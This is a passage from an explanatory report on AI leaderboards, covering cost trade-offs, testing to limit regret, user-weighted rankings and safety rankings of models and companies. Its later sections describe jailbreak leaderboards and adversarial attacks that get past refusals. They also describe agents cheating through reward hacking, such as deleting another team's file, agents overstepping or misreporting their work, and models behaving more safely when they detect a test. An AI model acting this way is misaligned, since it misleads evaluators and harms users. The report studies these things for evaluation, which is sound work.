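| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 | $3.80 more than Astra |

None of the three models beats another on both score and cost, so all three are on the Pareto frontier, and the choice between them depends on how much one more point is worth to the buyer. Moving from Sol to Astra adds 2 points and $4.97 per task, or about $2.49 per point. Moving from Astra to Opus adds one point and $3.80 per task. Sol is therefore the best choice if a point is worth less than about $2.49 per task to the buyer, Astra if it is worth between $2.49 and $3.80, and Opus if it is worth more.

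Few buyers could say what an index point is worth to them, but many know what a failure costs. If each extra point meant one more success in every 100 tasks, a point would be worth a hundredth of the cost of a failure. Sol would then be the best choice if a failure cost less than about $249, and Opus only if it cost more than $380. If a failure just meant that an employee spent an hour redoing the work, Sol, the third-ranked model, would be the best buy.

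Rounding makes these limits very uncertain. The true gap between Sol and Astra could be from 1 to 3 points, which puts the first limit between $1.66 and $4.97. The gap between Astra and Opus could be from 0 to 2 points, so the second limit is at least $1.90 and could be far higher than $3.80.

Astra may not be the best choice however much a buyer is willing to pay per point. If the true scores were 55.2, 56.7 and 58.2, the step from Sol to Astra would cost $3.31 per point and the step from Astra to Opus only $2.53. Anyone willing to pay for the first step would also pay for the second, so the best choice would change directly from Sol to Opus once a point is worth $2.92 to the buyer. Artificial Analysis describes Sol as "within 4 points" of Opus, which suggests a true gap of 3 to 4 points. Going straight from Sol to Opus would then cost between $2.19 and $2.92 per point.

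The dollar amounts also depend on the ranker's tasks. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.67 per task under the version of the index that Artificial Analysis used in early September. By September 29 it cost $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), and by late October $6.24, all at the same price per token. The ratio between models changed much less. Astra cost 4.5 times as much as Sol in September and 4.9 times as much in October. A buyer whose tasks cost about a tenth as much as the ranker's can divide the limits by ten, to about 25 and 38 cents per point.

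### Why a point has no fixed value

For most buyers, the value of an extra point depends on the model's current score and on the kind of work in which the point was earned. A constant value per point would make going from 35 to 36 worth as much as going from 57 to 58, and a point earned in physics worth as much as one earned in office work. A company that wants to stop checking a model's answers gains almost nothing from improvements until errors are rare enough, and then gains a great deal.

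The value of a lead also depends on the task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but was the model to use for difficult, complex or long tasks. The two models were six points apart in the table, a gap that may matter only to users who have such tasks.

The price of an extra point depends on which models the buyer can use. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 per task, and going from low to maximum effort cost about 39 cents per point on average. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for only 29 cents more per task than Opus at low effort. Someone who can buy only from Anthropic might reasonably pay for maximum effort, while someone who can use either company's models would find Opus's last three points, those above Sol's score, expensive.

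A buyer looking at a frontier sometimes has little to decide. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranks what it calls decision models, which pick an answer and report how confident they are. On November 8 the top three were within one point of each other, and prices ranged from $14 to $859 per million tasks. The leader, Drex Max v1.1, was on the frontier at $102, so a buyer who chose the top-ranked model would not have paid much.

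Frontiers also go out of date. On November 17, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's 57 points for less than a dollar per task, about 15% of Astra's cost. A buyer who had decided in October that Astra was the right compromise now had no reason to keep it based on score or cost. But a chart of score against cost doesn't show GPT-6.2 Sol's high hallucination rate, so a buyer who needs reliable facts has to look that up separately.

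### What a wrong choice costs

Regret is how much worse the chosen model is than the best one available for the buyer's purpose. Suppose a table ranks three models in the order A, B, C. On one buyer's tasks, A succeeds 70% of the time, B 76% and C 64%. If that buyer chooses A because it ranks first, the regret is 6 percentage points, or six more failures in every 100 tasks than with B.

Now suppose the buyer first gives A and B 200 tasks each and takes whichever succeeds more often. The standard error of the difference between their results is

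√(0.70 × 0.30/200 + 0.76 × 0.24/200) = 0.044,

or 4.4 points. B's true lead of 6 points is 1.35 times that, so B comes out ahead about 91% of the time. In the other 9% the buyer takes A and loses 6 points, which makes the expected loss 0.09 × 6, or about half a point.

A bigger test would reduce the loss further, but it is worthwhile only when the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost of the extra testing. Suppose the buyer will run 10,000 tasks, each failure costs $5, and running a test task on both models and marking the results costs $3. One percentage point in the success rate is then worth $500.

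| Tasks per model | Chance of choosing B | Expected loss in points | Expected loss in dollars | Cost of test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0 | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| 50 | 75% | 1.5 | $750 | $150 | $900 |
| 100 | 83% | 1.0 | $510 | $300 | $810 |
| 200 | 91% | 0.5 | $260 | $600 | $860 |
| 400 | 97% | 0.2 | $80 | $1,200 | $1,280 |

The first 50 tasks avoid three-quarters of the loss. The best size in the table is 100 tasks, because the next 100 would cost $300 and avoid only about $250 of loss.

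These figures apply when the two models' results are unrelated. If A and B got the same 200 tasks and their results differed on only 40, the chance of choosing B would rise from 91% to about 97% without any extra tasks. But testing can't make up for a bad shortlist. If the buyer had tested only A and C, it would at best have chosen A and kept the full regret of 6 points.

The buyer doesn't know the success rates in advance, but it can estimate A's lead on the buyer's own work and guess how far off that estimate might be. Suppose the true lead follows a bell curve centered on the estimate, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the buyer expects A to lead by 1 point, taking A untested loses about 1.5 points on average, worth about $770 here. If it expects a lead of 10 points, the average loss is only 0.04 points, or about $20. No test can save more than the average loss, so testing is worthwhile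 when the models are close but wastes money when they are far apart.

### Orders, scores and profiles

How much a buyer needs from a table depends on the decision.

| Decision | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Cheap choice that is easy to reverse | An order, plus prices |
| Large contract | A profile and the buyer's own test |
| Routing tasks among several models | A profile, ideally with results for each task |
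| Tracking progress over time | A score on a fixed scale |

Someone with only 100 tasks and the same $5 cost per failure would lose $30 by choosing A over B. Even the smallest test in the example costs $150, so they should take the highest-ranked model they can afford and switch if it performs poorly.

For a company with a million tasks, each point is worth $50,000. Doubling the test from 200 to 400 tasks would cost $600 and avoid about $18,000 of expected loss. The company also needs the profile, because upgrading to a model with a higher total can still worsen results on the work it cares about. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but three points lower on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, mainly because it left out key facts more often on a question-and-answer test.

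A large contract should also let the buyer change models. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored four points higher and cost 31% less per task, according to Artificial Analysis. At that pace, being able to switch may matter more than choosing the best model on the day of signing.

Routing means sending each task to the model that suits it best. Suppose half of a firm's work resembles FrontierCode and half resembles Terminal-Bench-Science. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 on FrontierCode and 59 on Terminal-Bench-Science, while GPT-6 Astra scored 42 and 63, so either model alone averages 52.5. Sending the coding to Opus and the science to Astra raises the average to 54.5, a gain that an overall ranking would not show. Some of that gain may be luck, because neither model's four-point lead was statistically clear.

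If the buyer can check results easily, as with code that has automatic tests, it can try a cheap model first and send only the failures to an expensive one. If the October index scores were success rates, GPT-6.1 Sol would fail on 45% of tasks. Passing those to Opus would bring the average cost to $1.27 + 0.45 × $10.04, or $5.79 per task. This is less than Opus or Astra costs alone, and the pair would solve at least as many tasks as Opus. The real cost might be higher, because the tasks that Sol fails are probably longer than average. How many more tasks the pair would solve depends on how often both models fail on the same ones, which even a full profile doesn't show.

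A ranking is useless for tracking progress, because some model is always first. GPT-6 Astra was second on the Intelligence Index in late October and no better than fifth three weeks later, although its score was still 57. Scores can also mislead if the test changes. New versions of the index moved GPT-6 Astra's score by several points. In October Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index, which puts models from different periods on one continuous scale. A company can make similar comparisons by keeping its own test tasks and running them on each new model.

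Deciding whether a model is safe enough to use requires a fixed threshold rather than a comparison with other models.

### Letting readers set the weights

A ranker can also let readers choose the weights. Artificial Analysis has a tool that recommends models based on the reader's priorities for intelligence, speed and cost. Dynaboard, an older system, lets users weight measures such as accuracy, robustness and efficiency.

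*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) applied the idea to 135,634 votes on 53 models from Arena's July 2025 release. AI models, with some manual correction, sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics and 53 broader categories. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, so the overall ranking gives a lot of weight to what developers want.

They then ranked the models by win rate within each category. The rankings for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage each matched the overall ranking closely, with a Spearman's rho above 0.93. Rho was 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for building web pages, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

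The largest deviation by a single model was in mathematics, where MiniMax-M1 won 138 votes and lost 30. It ranked first in mathematics but 19th overall. Its win rate in mathematics was more than eight standard errors from its win rate elsewhere, which chance can't plausibly explain, even among 53 models and 53 categories. The lower correlations are harder to interpret, because categories with fewer votes have noisier rankings.

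Votes can be unreliable even in the right category. Jung and colleagues had two AI models check the answers to mathematics problems with a definite solution. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters who picked a winner or called a tie chose the correct answer only 74% of the time. Voters also picked a winner for 79% of the more than 1,000 prompts that were just greetings.

The researchers built an interface in which readers select categories, give some of them double weight and see the ranking change. Readers can also open the prompts behind each result. Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI each used the interface in a 45-minute interview to choose one of ten models for a particular job, such as customer service or tutoring.

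The participants did more than adjust weights. One excluded mathematics topics too advanced for the intended students. Another dismissed a 100% win rate because it came from too few votes, and a third added related categories to get a larger sample. A participant who had considered Claude Opus the best model found that Gemini Pro did better on the chosen categories.

This shows that experienced people can use such a table sensibly, but not that they choose better models with it. Jung and colleagues had no comparison group using an ordinary table, and they didn't test the chosen models on the participants' work. They also warn that readers may set weights that reflect narrow goals or their organization's biases. A reader who keeps adjusting the weights until a favorite model comes first learns nothing from the ranking, so a team should agree on its weights before seeing it.

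### How organizations use league tables

There is little evidence about how organizations use these tables, and most of it comes from small sets of interviews. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy. Academic researchers generally accepted public benchmarks as a measure of progress. People in product and policy work often found them inadequate for real decisions and built their own tests or used other methods. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. This is close to the procedure described above, in which buyers use the table to narrow the field and then decide with their own test.

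For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and seven relied heavily on trying models themselves. The paper's main finding is that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. This finding is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, because five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study and only three described using them to narrow their options.

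Public bodies may rely even less on systematic comparison. Dalerci and colleagues report that German institutions often choose a model by its media coverage or country of origin, though they base this on their experience of working with these institutions, not on a survey. Dartmouth College's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison* (2026) recounts how a staff member spent days trying to identify the best model in the college's chat service and concluded that there wasn't one.

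None of these studies followed an organization through a purchase or measured whether using a table led to a better choice. The interviews are a better guide to what people want from a table. Seven of the eight researchers who spoke to Sadeghi and colleagues wanted it to show cost, and five wanted separate scores for different kinds of task.

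## What a safety ranking can and cannot tell a decision-maker

Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to use may need to reject every model in a table. A ranking gives no grounds for doing that, because it shows only how safe the models are relative to each other. The model in first place may still be too unsafe to use, and the one in last place may be safe enough.

Arena's first table of agent safety, published on December 3, 2026, shows how often 15 open-weight models complied with dangerous requests while working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the safest model was the American company Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which complied in 3.6% of runs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was second with 8.4%, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash was last with 44.2%.

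If a public service used Inkling and received 10,000 such requests a month, Inkling would comply with about 360, which the service's owner might well consider too many. M3.1 Flash might still be acceptable for sorting a company's own stock records if only a few trusted employees could give it instructions.

### Thresholds and grades

A threshold is a fixed level that a model must reach, whatever the other models score. Here are three possible limits on compliance, applied to Arena's figures:

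| Highest rate allowed | Inkling 2 Small (3.6%) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (8.4%) | M3.1 Flash (44.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 5% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 10% | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The models rank in the same order in each row, but the decision is different. With a 1% limit, the buyer should either use none of the three or add other safeguards. With a 10% limit, Inkling and Kimi both qualify, and the buyer can choose between them on quality and price.

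The top score in a safety table is often lower than a reader might assume. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) reported mean safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2%, so even the best of those models, now long out of date, gave an unsafe answer about one time in seven. Scores can also depend on how hard the tester tries to get an unsafe answer. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* ranked GPT-5.2 first on standard safety tests, with an average safe rate of 91.59%. The full study, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), found worst-case safe rates below 6% under adversarial testing, in which the tester uses tricks to get around a model's refusals.

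In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI published a ranking together with a minimum standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI's researchers broke known attacks into parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. They estimated that breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro with such an attack would cost less than $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

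The minimum standard includes only defenses that some developers already use, so no developer can easily dismiss it as impractical. It is still partly relative, because the best defenses in use today may be too weak.

A grade can fall between a rank and a threshold. In its AILuminate benchmark, the industry consortium MLCommons grades chat systems against a reference made up of available models. Suppose the reference models give unsafe answers to 2% of prompts, and a system earns a good grade by doing no worse. Unlike a rank, this grade doesn't depend on which other systems are in the table. But if the grader later switched to reference models that fail on only 1% of prompts, the system could lose its grade without becoming less safe. In *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons warns that a good grade does not mean a system is "risk free" and notes that the benchmark uses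 single artificial prompts, covers only listed hazards and has substantial uncertainty.

Showing that a model meets a strict threshold can take far more data than ranking it. If a model complies with none of *n* independent harmful requests, the tester can be 95% confident that its true compliance rate is below about 3/*n*. A perfect record on 735 requests, the number in Arena's test, would only show that the rate was below about 0.4%. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests without a failure.

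### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

A model that refused everything would never help a criminal, but it would also be useless, so testers include harmless requests too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes an older test of this kind, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that look similar. The lab marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the leading models well.

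The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, scores 56 models on five tests. Four are public: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common tricks. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the score as a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

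Two invented models show what that extra weight can do, assuming an ordinary weighted average:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Equal weights | 75% weight on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 98% | 80% | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| Helpful | 90% | 96% | 93.0 | 91.5 |

If refusals have weight *w*, Cautious scores 80 + 18*w* and Helpful scores 96 − 6*w*. Cautious therefore ranks first once *w* exceeds two-thirds.

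A weighted average can still rank a model that refuses everything above a more useful one. With a 75% weight on refusing harmful requests, the model that refuses everything would score 75, while a model that refused 65% of harmful requests and answered 98% of harmless ones would score 73.25. A high enough minimum for each rate would exclude both.

The better choice between Cautious and Helpful depends on what people ask and how bad a harmful answer would be. Suppose a service gets 100 harmful requests a month and 2,000 harmless ones that resemble them. Cautious would comply with 2 harmful requests and refuse 400 harmless ones. Helpful would comply with 10 and refuse 80. Choosing Cautious prevents one harmful answer for every 40 additional harmless requests it refuses. That is a good trade if the harmful answers would help someone build a biological weapon, but perhaps not if they would only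 repeat information found in any library.

Artificial Analysis justifies the extra weight by pointing to the kind of harm it tests. The first version covers areas such as offensive cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where almost everyone agrees that a model should refuse. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends on context. It also leaves deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), malicious tool calls and sexual images made without consent for later versions.

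These omissions can matter a great deal to a buyer. XSafeAI found that most models did well on tests of refusing harmful requests, but Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on a test of social bias. An employer choosing a model to help with job applications would learn little about that problem from a ranking based on refusal tests.

The index also tests closed and open-weight models under different conditions. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with whatever filters the developers apply. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. This is a fair comparison for someone worried about criminals, who can download an open-weight model and run it without any filter.

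A hospital that plans to run an open-weight model behind a filter needs to know how safe the combined system would be, which the index doesn't measure. If the model alone refuses 80% of harmful requests and the filter catches three-quarters of the rest, the combined system stops 95%. The index reports only the 80%, which is a reason to use a filter. The hospital would also have to measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

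### One attempt or five

For its agent-safety table, Arena took 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations with AI. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud or violations of privacy, and a model should refuse all of them. Arena gave each request to each model five times in a sandbox, a test environment with no internet connection or real accounts. Another AI system then judged whether the model had helped.

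On average, the 15 models complied in about 15% of single runs. If a request counts as a failure when the model complies in any of the five runs, the average failure rate is 28.8%. For M3.1 Flash, the rate rises from 44.2% to 68.3%.

If M3.1 Flash had been equally likely to comply with every request, at 44.2% per run, it would have complied at least once in five runs with about 95% of them (1 − 0.558⁵). The actual figure was much lower because its chance of complying varied by request. It refused nearly a third of the requests all five times and must have complied with many others repeatedly. Retrying therefore helps an attacker, but less than the single-run rate would suggest.

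The choice of statistic can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose model X always complies with the same 10% of requests and refuses the rest, while model Y has a 5% chance of complying with each request.

| | Single runs | Any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 10% |
| Y | 5% | 23% |

Y is safer for a company worried about an employee who makes one bad request, but X is safer against someone who will keep trying. Anyone who publishes a table with only one of these rates should state which concern it addresses.

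The number of people trying matters too. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, includes results from public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the November 2026 contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 26% of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once, and those who did averaged 133 successes each. A low success rate per attempt can hide a small group of skilled people who get through repeatedly. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%.

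First place in Arena's table is fairly secure. Inkling leads Kimi by 4.8 points, which is almost four standard errors even if the four repeats of each request added no information. The meaning of that lead is less clear, because in 29.5% of cases a model took some action before finally refusing, and a final refusal is of little use if the agent has already, for example, sent an email.

An agent can also look safe because it isn't capable enough to do the harm. For this reason, *SafeArena*, a separate benchmark of agents that use websites, adjusts its safety score for capability. A buyer who only wants to avoid harm from today's model can use the unadjusted rate, but that rate may get worse if a developer makes the model more capable without making it more willing to refuse.

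Arena found that models complied more often with fraud requests (18.9%) than with cyberattack requests (11.6%). Models complied 26.9% of the time when their first response was to use a tool, compared with 2.1% when they first replied in words. But a model may go straight to its tools when a request looks harmless, so this gap doesn't prove that making agents write before they act would prevent harm.

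The table is a preview, and no human pressed the models further after a refusal. Arena plans to test closed models the same way, but until then the table can't show whether Inkling is safer than any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### What the other tables measure

Refusing harmful requests is only part of safety. Arena's Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, covers how models behave when the user has asked for nothing wrong. According to IT之家, it checks whether models take actions nobody requested, misattribute statements or facts, or falsely claim to have finished a task.

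Gray Swan's tracker, launched on December 1, has 17 benchmarks on subjects from biological weapons to sycophancy. One measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the benchmark's 25 scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

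Gray Swan shows each benchmark separately. These are its results for three models released in November, where lower is better:

| | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

On these three measures Astra dominates Sol, and Sol dominates Neon, so no choice of weights could change the order, though some of the gaps between Astra and Sol are small enough to be noise. The order also holds only for these hazards. Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer, so it would be a poor choice where the main danger is a confident false statement.

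An average of safety tests can hide a serious weakness on one of them. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, described in the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages six tests into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. A model that scored 5 on five tests and 65 on the sixth would average 15 and rank above a model that scored 20 on all six. If the sixth test were about biological weapons, few people would call the first model safer.

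The tables have few models in common, but some comparisons are possible.

| Table | Question | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, July | What does it cost to break the safeguards? | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both held |
| Arena's Alignment Index, October | Does the model overstep or misreport its work? | OpenAI models led; Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth |
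| Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, December | Does the agent cheat? | GPT-6.2 Astra led; the top seven were all from the two companies |

These results are compatible because Claude models can rank a few places lower for overstepping and misreporting than for cheating, and the October table came out before GPT-6.2 Astra. The tables would conflict if they measured the same behavior in the same version of a model and ranked it very differently.

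Google's models show the risk of judging a model by its developer. In Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A model's score on ordinary test questions also doesn't measure its resistance to a deliberate attack. Gemini 3 Pro came second to GPT-5.2 on XSafeAI's standard tests, but an attack costing under $300 broke its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

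Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tests. But the gap for any one of them may be small or large, as the range from 3.6% to 44.2% in Arena's table shows.

### When a model recognizes a test

A safety test is meant to predict what a model will do in real use. It can't do this if the model behaves better whenever it detects a test. Arena argued in October that fixed benchmarks fail once models detect that they are being tested, and gave this as a reason for its new safety work.

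Suppose model A complies with 1% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't, while model B complies with 4% either way. A suspects a test in 80% of test runs but only 5% of real conversations.

| | Rate in the test | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% | 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6% |
| B | 4% | 4% |

A, which is better at recognizing tests, comes first in the table, although B is less than half as likely to comply in real use.

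If awareness of being tested affected every model equally, the ranking would stay the same, but a model could meet a threshold in the test and exceed it in real use. Suppose each model complied three times as often in real use as in the test. The safest model in the table would still be the safest in use, but one that passed a 5% limit with a rate of 3% would comply 9% of the time. Anyone relying on a threshold therefore has more reason to worry about awareness than someone who only compares models.

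Arena uses requests from real conversations, which should make its test harder for a model to detect, though a sandbox with no internet connection may still reveal that it is a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents developers from training on them, but a model could still detect that the situation is artificial.

A tester can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected a test, then compare how often it complies in runs with and without those signs. A large difference would be a warning, but it would not give the model's true compliance rate, because the model may detect a test without mentioning it, and the requests that look most like tests may also be the most obviously harmful. A cleaner experiment would replace artificial details with realistic ones and keep the request the same.

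### Grading companies

Some tables rank the companies that make the models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven independent experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for losing control of very advanced AI), governance, and information sharing. They used absolute standards instead of comparing the companies with one another. A company's overall score is the plain average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

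| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

A ranking shows which company did best, but a reader needs the grades to judge whether it did well. Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index, yet eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that no major lab scored above a C+. In existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place with a D+. One expert complained of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences in the largest risks were marginal.

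A small difference in score can change a letter grade, however. The letters in the table are consistent with rounding down, with a C+ starting at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, though the report's text lists its grade as a C+. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, so a rise of 0.24 in a single area would have made the headline about C+ grades false.

Rounding also hides why Z.ai ranks one place above Alibaba Cloud, lower in the table. Alibaba's letter grade is higher in governance and at least as high in the other five areas, but Z.ai leads by 0.01 points overall because of score differences that the letters don't show.

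The table also combines how companies' models behave with how the companies are run. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C- for current harms, which includes safety tests of their models, while Meta got a D-. Meta still ranks above both because it did better in other areas, such as publishing a safety framework. A buyer concerned about a model's answers would give the current harms grade more weight than a regulator deciding which company to inspect would.

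Missing information also makes the ranking harder to interpret, because the institute relies mostly on public documents and can't always distinguish a company with poor practices from one that doesn't publicize good ones. It also sent every company a survey, and answering counts toward the score. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. xAI didn't, for the first time since the index began, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing answers may explain some of that fall, though the experts also criticized xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors.

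### Whether these tables change what companies do

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and its grade went from D to D+, after it published a more detailed safety framework. A ranking is supposed to encourage this kind of change, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe are at least as likely as the index to have prompted the new framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks in the same period. Meta also rose partly because other companies declined.

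Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which hold the top four places, all weakened or dropped their most demanding commitments, which were promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. A company can keep its rank when its rivals relax their standards at the same time, but grades against a fixed standard should fall for all of them.

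A company can improve the documents that reviewers read without changing its behavior. Reviewers gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta credit for some of their whistleblowing arrangements but found that the companies' records didn't match their policies. For example, they cited Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

Companies have responded more to particular criticisms than to the ranking itself. Z.ai and Alibaba deny American allegations of military ties. The panel criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the company's system had been used. Amodei also said that even use in the strike would not cross Anthropic's red lines, because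 a human had made the final decision.

Wider evidence that rankings influence developers is also weak. Stanford researchers published rankings of developers' transparency in October 2023 and May 2024, and Stanford HAI reports that transparency improved in 2024 but declined in 2025. The rankings may have contributed to the improvement, but they didn't prevent the decline. Researchers could test whether such rankings have an effect by comparing practices that an index grades with similar ones that it doesn't, before and after companies learn what it will measure.
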